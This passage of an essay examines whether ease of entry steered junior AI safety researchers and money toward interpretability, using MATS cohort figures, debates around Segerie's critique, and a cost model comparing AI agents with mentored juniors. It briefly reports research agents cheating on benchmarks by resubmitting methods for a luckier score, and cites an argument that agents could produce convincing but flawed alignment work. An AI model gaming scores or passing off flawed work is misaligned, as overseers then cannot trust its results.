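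The two studies are compatible, since Chen and colleagues gave their agents a reliable score and hundreds of quick attempts, while Kirgis and colleagues asked their agents to decide what would count as an answer. Neither study compared agents with mentored junior researchers, which matters because Nanda thinks a mentor can quickly supply the judgement that beginners lack. An agent might benefit from the same help, but Kirgis and colleagues deliberately gave their agents no guidance specific to the questions.

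The features that make a project easy for a newcomer also tend to make it easy to automate. A bounded question, a small model and quick feedback let a student finish within weeks, and they let Chen's agents test more than a hundred methods in two days. Within interpretability, agents are well suited to searching for a circuit that preserves a model's performance. Judging whether the resulting explanation is right, and whether it matters for safety, is closer to what agents failed to do in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

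Automating more research could also make checking the results the main constraint. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that many important alignment tasks are vague and hard to supervise, so agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Chen and colleagues chose benchmarks partly to avoid this danger. Even so, their monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often an agent resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

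The model helps show when an agent would replace a junior researcher. Suppose an agent could do a project in A for $5,000, with the usual 2 mentor hours a week and the same direct value of 1, but no training value. With only 12 mentor hours, six agent projects are worth 6, compared with 9 for six junior researchers, because mentoring a person also trains them. But the agents would cost $30,000 instead of $360,000. With 40 mentor hours, the best use of $600,000 is a mixture. Nine junior researchers and eleven agent projects are worth 24.5, compared with 15 for ten junior researchers alone, because the agents use the mentor time left over when the money for people runs out.

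Junior researchers can also direct agents themselves. Chen was in the Anthropic Fellows Program during the study, and the work included choosing benchmarks, designing the rules and catching agents that broke them. If agents let a junior researcher complete a more valuable project with the same supervision, *v* rises. But *t* may fall if the researcher never learns to notice errors in the code or reasoning.

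### A project's results and its value as training

If an agent can produce a starter project's result for a few hundred dollars, that result is worth little as research. The project may still be worth doing as training, just as students benefit from repeating experiments with known answers. One MATS mentor thought that becoming a good researcher depended partly on the hours spent doing research, even on projects that fail.

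Supervising also trains mentors. Another MATS mentor considered the research from the winter program less important than the experience of supervising it, and estimated that they could take on more people three to six months sooner as a result. This adds to a program's training value, because the field will have more mentor hours later.

A funder who relies on the value of training should say so explicitly, because training has to be worth much more when the results are worth little. If the direct value of A in the example fell to zero, training ten people would be worth 5, a third of what B offers for the same money. To match B, each person's training would have to be worth 1.5, three times the assumed figure. Evidence for that would have to come from participants' later careers rather than from papers.

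The kind of project also matters. Kirgis's agents struggled most to judge when evidence was strong enough and when to start again, so people may most need to learn these skills. A student who retraces a known circuit gets little practice in either. Working on an open question about a current model gives much more practice but takes more of a mentor's time.

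## Did ease of entry steer people and money toward interpretability?

Many junior researchers chose interpretability over other parts of AI safety, and it was easy to start on, but that may not be why they chose it. Ease of entry steered people toward the field if fewer would have entered it had the work been equally promising but harder to start. It steered money if grantmakers would have funded something else in that case.

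Nobody can observe where people and money would have gone if interpretability had been harder to enter, so the evidence has to be indirect. The strongest evidence is someone giving ease as a reason for a decision, such as a student who says she picked a topic because she could start at once, or a funder who praises the low cost per trainee in a grant report. It would also help to find that the easiest topics kept attracting the most people even though experts didn't rate them as the most valuable. An organisation's decision to cut back a topic is weaker evidence, because it shows that the organisation thought it had too much of that topic, but the excess could have had causes other than ease of entry.

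### Interpretability's share of MATS cohorts

MATS published figures on its research topics for two cohorts and a target for a third. It is also large enough to affect the whole field. Rocket and colleagues compared its cohorts of about 60 people with a total of roughly 500 technical AI safety researchers.

| Cohort | What MATS counted | All interpretability | Mechanistic only | Evaluations and demonstrations |
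|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | final projects | – | about 20% | about 33% |
| Winter 2023–24 | scholars | 44% | – | 18% |
| Winter 2023–24 | final presentations | 52% | 37% | – |
| Summer 2024 (planned) | scholars | 35% | – | 17% |

The rows measure different things. The summer 2023 figures, from Rocket, Gil and colleagues' *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, cover talks at a closing symposium. Some projects fell into several categories, and some scholars' work didn't appear. The 44 per cent for the following winter is a share of people. The 52 per cent is the share of presentations that featured interpretability in any form, so a talk about detecting jailbreaks might be included even if the speaker worked mainly on evaluations. The 37 per cent covers only mechanistic interpretability.

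Mechanistic projects give the fairest comparison between the first two cohorts. Their share rose from about a fifth to 37 per cent in half a year. In summer 2023, evaluations and demonstrations outnumbered mechanistic projects. Simple evaluations are about as easy to start on as patching experiments, so the summer mix is compatible with newcomers preferring accessible topics in general, but it doesn't suggest that ease gave mechanistic interpretability a particular advantage.

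After the winter program, Rocket and colleagues called mechanistic interpretability "relatively over-represented" and planned to reduce its share in favour of evaluations, scalable oversight and control. MATS also planned an advisory board of senior researchers to help choose mentors. For the next summer, it aimed to reduce interpretability from 44 to 35 per cent of scholars and raise oversight and control from 17 to 27 per cent, with the share for evaluations almost unchanged.

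MATS was growing, so if it met its target, slightly more people worked on interpretability after the cut than before. In a winter cohort of 63, 44 per cent is about 28 people. The summer 2024 cohort had about 90, and 35 per cent of that is about 32. Interpretability was still going to be the largest track, and it attracted the most interest among the 1,331 applicants and 54 prospective mentors whose preferences MATS had recorded by then.

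One mentor counted about 8 mechanistic interpretability mentors out of 23 in the winter and 11 out of 39 for that summer, a fall from 35 to 28 per cent. Nanda replied that the number of scholars matters much more than the number of mentors, since he alone had supervised ten. Those ten were more than a third of the winter's interpretability scholars. If he had taken two instead and nobody had filled the other places, interpretability's share of scholars would have been 36 per cent rather than 44.

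MATS doesn't seem to have published a comparable breakdown for any later cohort. The only indirect sign here is the share of fellows in Nanda's own group, which fell from about 16 per cent in the winter 2023–24 cohort to about 8 per cent in the one that began in January 2026, assuming MATS took its usual 100 fellows. Other interpretability mentors could easily have made up the difference, so it isn't clear whether the correction lasted.

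### Segerie's counts

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, the best-known complaint about people being steered toward the field, came out before the winter cohort. In it, Segerie gave several reasons for thinking that too many junior researchers worked on interpretability. In the ARENA course that ended in June 2023, 14 of 16 final projects were on the subject. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other technical hackathons. The interpretability groups at MATS were among the hardest to get into, and Segerie worried that people who tried hard and failed then lost motivation.

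Ease of entry should matter most at hackathons, because a weekend leaves little time for work that is hard to start. But the hackathons also differed in other ways, including their speakers, and Nanda spoke at one on interpretability in January 2023. The competition for places at MATS is evidence of popularity, but ease alone explains it less well, because an applicant who only wanted the easiest way into AI safety would have had reason to choose a less crowded group.

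Segerie's own account is more direct evidence. He recalled that he had a background in mathematics and machine learning, asked how he could reuse it, and ended up in interpretability "without asking too many questions". He then taught at EffiSciences, where all the students had been interested in interpretability at the end of the last three bootcamps. He thought he had sent too many people into the field and was trying to stop.

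The ARENA organiser who said that final projects were for practising engineering was objecting to Segerie's use of the course. The organiser was almost certainly Callum McDougall, ARENA's founder, since he had just run the course. He added that the original plan hadn't even been to encourage safety-specific topics. Participants chose interpretability because they had spent a lot of time around people doing interesting work in it, and because it seemed a good way to practise engineering and get a feel for research. When he asked participants how the course had changed their views, some had become more positive about mechanistic interpretability and others more negative.

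This is a good answer to the charge that ARENA was wasting research effort. It also supports the claim about steering, because exposure and convenience can lead people to a topic for reasons that have little to do with its safety value. The course supplied much of the exposure. An early version spent eight days on transformers and mechanistic interpretability, using a lot of Nanda's open teaching material, and seven days on reinforcement learning. A student who finished it could start a patching project right away, but would have needed new skills for most other safety topics.

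McDougall later spent about six months on Anthropic's interpretability team and then did similar work at Google DeepMind. He therefore had a personal reason to defend the field, but his career also shows that a subject people take up for convenience can become a serious profession.

Another commenter thought so many juniors chose interpretability because it was "almost the only thing that junior researchers can productively work on". If that were true, juniors would have had hardly any alternatives, so ease of entry would have done more than influence their choices. The claim is too strong for 2026, when evaluations and fixes for known failures also offer inexpensive first projects. It may have been closer to the truth in 2023, before Apollo published its guide to evaluations and when there was less teaching material for other subjects.

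By the time Segerie reviewed his essay, sparse autoencoders and a related set of methods for steering models had made him more optimistic about interpretability, and he thought some of his original claims were now wrong. He still stood by what he had said about the community's priorities. The two judgements are consistent, because a field can make progress and still have too large a share of the newcomers.

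### Quick feedback as a merit

Ngo's reply to Segerie was mostly about how to choose research. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it, and that Galileo couldn't have justified astronomy by its practical benefits. He thought alignment researchers spend too much time reasoning backwards from the outcome they want and too little looking for work that gives useful feedback now. He considered interpretability the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, but he accepted, based on Segerie's numbers, that people were probably giving interpretability too much weight.

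Kidd defended MATS on similar grounds. A commenter on the summer 2023 retrospective by Rocket and colleagues worried that the program was favoring projects with clear feedback and visible results over more speculative and neglected work. Kidd replied that projects that often "touch reality" tend to have the highest expected value. He added that MATS also supported less established ideas, including theoretical work on the nature of agents, partly in case one of them changed how the field thinks.

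When a third person asked what the shares should have been, the critic suggested about half the actual figures or less, especially for evaluations and demonstrations. That would have meant about 10 per cent for mechanistic interpretability and at most 17 per cent for evaluations. So the critic, who had complained most directly that summer about the pull of quick feedback, thought it had distorted evaluations more than interpretability.

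Kidd and his critic were both describing quick feedback. Learning within days whether an experiment worked makes a project easier for a beginner and also makes the research more reliable. If interpretability attracts people because its experiments give fast answers, their choice can be described as either steering by ease or good judgement. Surveying experts on each agenda's ease and safety value might separate the two, but only if enough agendas scored high on one and low on the other.

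The defenders' argument applies better to some projects than to others. With activation patching, a student can quickly learn whether one head affects a model's answer, but not whether the finding will help anyone detect a deceptive model, which is the feedback that matters for safety. Autoencoder researchers also got quick feedback from reconstruction error, but it turned out to be a poor guide to usefulness.

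A commenter on Segerie's essay, probably Ngo again, suggested that so many people worked on interpretability mainly because they saw no alternative as promising. He thought the best way to change this would be to argue clearly and in detail for something else. Segerie had listed alternatives, such as technical work for AI governance and benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, but admitted he had not argued for them at length.

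### Selection without a preference for ease

Wentworth argued in 2024 that selection effects favour people who do easy work, which could happen even if nobody preferred such work. Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between an easy topic and a hard one. Each year, 60 per cent of those on the easy topic get a result they can show a funder, compared with 20 per cent of those on the hard one, and anyone without a result leaves.

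| | Easy topic | Hard topic | Share on the easy topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After one year | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| After two years | 18 | 2 | 90% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why looking for decisions that cite ease of entry could miss its effect entirely. Even if every newcomer in the example chose a topic purely for its safety value and funders judged each person fairly by their results, the easy topic would still end up with nine tenths of the field.

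If this kind of selection were the main cause, experienced researchers should be more concentrated in interpretability than beginners, because they have been through more rounds of selection. But Segerie was confident that too many juniors worked on interpretability and less sure about senior researchers, and he noted that Redwood and Conjecture had partly moved away from it. This is only one person's impression, and many senior researchers entered the field when the choice of topics was different. Still, it suggests that the excess of juniors came mainly from how people entered the field, and less from who stayed in it.

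Wentworth has a stake in the claim that the field undervalues hard problems, since he mentored at MATS in summer 2023 and his own work is more theoretical. His argument also applies to any topic that gives visible results. It explains why evaluations might grow as well as interpretability, but it can't explain why the balance between them changed so much between two MATS cohorts.

### Whether people believed in the work

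The simplest alternative explanation is that people thought interpretability would reduce the risk from AI. Several experienced researchers clearly did. When Segerie quoted Hubinger on how hard it would be to detect deception with interpretability tools, Hubinger replied that he thought the other methods were even harder, and that good safety evaluations would probably need interpretability. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind described his colleagues' work as mainly a bet on creating new capabilities for other alignment methods to use, such as letting AI debaters criticise each other's internal reasoning. Neither mentioned that the work was easy to start.

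A junior researcher in the same discussion said that interpretability was grounded, close to a natural science, and likely to become useful for alignment over time. Nanda's training phase at MATS included a discussion of whether mechanistic interpretability is useful at all, so his trainees at least encountered the question. Another 14 people audited the winter training, knowing they couldn't continue to the research phase. They evidently wanted to learn the subject, though their attendance doesn't show why.

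MATS also asked its scholars to explain the safety value of their projects, but only halfway through the research phase. Each scholar submitted a plan that described a risk from AI, explained how the research would reduce it, and set out the work to be done. In summer 2023, according to Rocket and colleagues, scholars tended to lose the most marks on the first two parts and did better on planning the work. By the winter most of the gap had gone, with median marks of 15 out of 20 for the risk and 32 out of 40 for each of the other parts.

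These marks cover every subject at MATS, and a weak explanation doesn't prove that someone chose a topic for convenience. Many scholars accepted their mentor's view of what was important, which is sensible for a beginner, so the mentors' beliefs often mattered most.

### Mentors and the programs that choose them

Between summer 2023 and the following winter, the share of mechanistic projects nearly doubled, although the ease of experimenting on GPT-2 small barely changed. Only six of the fifteen MATS mentors from the summer were among the 23 listed for the winter. Nanda and Sharkey, who both worked on interpretability, returned. Owain Evans, whose research on evaluating models' capabilities MATS had supported, was not on the winter list. Because MATS chooses mentors first and lets them pick their scholars, the mix of topics largely depends on who agrees to supervise.

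MATS had less choice of mentors than its selectivity with applicants might suggest. In the summer, it turned away only about two people who had offered to supervise. When it tried to add governance, it approached seven governance and strategy researchers for the summer program, but only one was interested. It had little more success in the winter. After it contacted 25 more for later cohorts, seven expressed interest, and four were due to supervise in summer 2024.

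Akash, who works in AI policy, didn't accept that supply explained everything. In a comment on the winter retrospective by Rocket and colleagues, he argued that MATS partly determines a cohort's interests because it selects both mentors and scholars. He guessed that the process gave too much weight to interpretability and too little to governance. He noted that ERA, another research fellowship, planned for two thirds of its fellows to work on governance or technical governance. Kidd replied that ERA and similar programs were already using much of the available governance talent. Both could be right, since a program can shape its applicants' interests and still be unable to find the mentors it wants.

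None of the six questions MATS asked about prospective mentors concerned how easy their research was to start. Ease could still have influenced how many places a mentor got, by affecting how many scholars they could handle. That winter MATS allocated places by the value it expected from each additional scholar. Rocket and colleagues mention that one scholar for a new mentor might be worth more than an eighth scholar for an experienced one, yet Nanda received ten. He could pick the best people from his online phase, which probably made the extra places look safe.

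If so, places went to interpretability because one mentor, Nanda, could select and supervise many people. Ease of entry contributed, since short, inexpensive projects make a selection process like his possible. But other mentors in the same subject took far fewer scholars, so most of the effect probably came from Nanda's methods and his willingness to spend time on them.

### Laboratory jobs and prestige

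Before the winter career fair, 23 scholars told MATS which organisations they would most like to see there, and the top three were Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Kidd attributed this to the scholars' research, since laboratories had leading teams in interpretability and in oversight and control. Akash thought that some people also chose those subjects because they wanted to work at a laboratory.

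Nanda, who acknowledged that working at Google DeepMind biased him, thought the preference was reasonable for the 44 per cent who had worked on interpretability. He could name only Apollo and various academic groups as main employers for mechanistic interpretability work outside the laboratories. A student who learned to trace circuits in 2023 was therefore preparing for jobs at some of the best-known companies in AI. The prospect of those jobs is a strong alternative explanation to ease of entry, and it would have attracted people even if first projects took a year.

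Hope of such a job could have attracted people even though few of the winter scholars seem to have got one.

Mentors' ratings suggest that prestige wasn't the main motive for most scholars. Mentors scored how strongly each scholar wanted to reduce the risk from AI, with 5 out of 10 for someone who might change direction entirely if the work became too inconvenient. The median was 8, and 85 per cent scored at least 6. Among those who scored 5 or lower, 63 per cent had a mentor at a laboratory, compared with 27 per cent of the others. This difference may come from only a few people. If mentors rated 56 scholars, as they did on other questions, about five of the eight low scorers had a mentor at a laboratory, compared with the two expected at the others' rate. One commenter doubted that mentors who had chosen laboratories were the right people to judge.

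Ease of entry probably influenced what newcomers chose to work on in courses and hackathons, where organisers and participants gave convenience and fit as reasons. It is much less likely to explain the mix of research areas at MATS, where changes of mentor quickly shifted each area's share while ease of entry stayed the same. Nobody has estimated how many people would have worked on something else if interpretability had been harder to enter.

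MATS could improve on this with data it already has. From 2024 to 2026, free tools made it easier to start interpretability work, while disappointing results lowered many researchers' opinion of sparse autoencoders. If the share of applicants who wanted to work on autoencoders did not fall, ease of entry would be a more likely explanation for their choice. If it did fall, applicants were probably responding to judgements of the method's value.

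### Why the case is weaker for money

Much of the money for junior interpretability research reached it without any grantmaker choosing the topic. MATS put the full cost of a place at $35,000, so the winter's 28 or so interpretability scholars account for about $1 million. Donors were paying for MATS as a whole, and the topics depended on its mentors. If ease of entry brought more people into interpretability, more money would have gone to it too, even if no donor considered how easy the field was to enter.

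Kidd wrote in the discussion of the summer 2023 program that MATS chose mentors partly based on funders' preferences, and that he wanted a wider range of funders so that MATS could support more speculative research. Rocket and colleagues add that the amount MATS raised depended partly on how enthusiastic funders were about its mentors. None of them says which mentors the funders liked or why. A funder who favored an interpretability mentor might have been thinking of safety, the mentor's reputation or how many people the mentor could train.

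Critics who thought funding was unbalanced gave other reasons. Segerie wrote that most AI safety money went to alignment and that governance was relatively neglected. Another commenter said funding had shifted heavily towards research that laboratories can do. Neither gave figures, but if the commenter is right, the shift suggests prestige or belief in the laboratories' approach rather than ease of entry, since much of the laboratories' research is expensive and hard for a beginner to start.

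Grantmakers' published reasons don't support a causal claim either. Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for proposals gave safety reasons for the funding and mentioned starter projects only as advice to applicants. Redwood spent money on REMIX partly to train people, but it was running its own program, not making grants. Grantmakers may have privately valued ease of entry, or supported interpretability because so many promising people were already applying to work on it, but the public record doesn't settle whether they did.

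Records of individual applications, such as those from the winter scholars who asked the Long-Term Future Fund for money to continue, would be a better test. If the fund had approved interpretability applicants more often than others whose projects its reviewers rated equally valuable, and the reviewers had mentioned quick or inexpensive results in their notes, this would be good evidence that ease of entry steered money toward interpretability. The published totals don't break the decisions down by topic.
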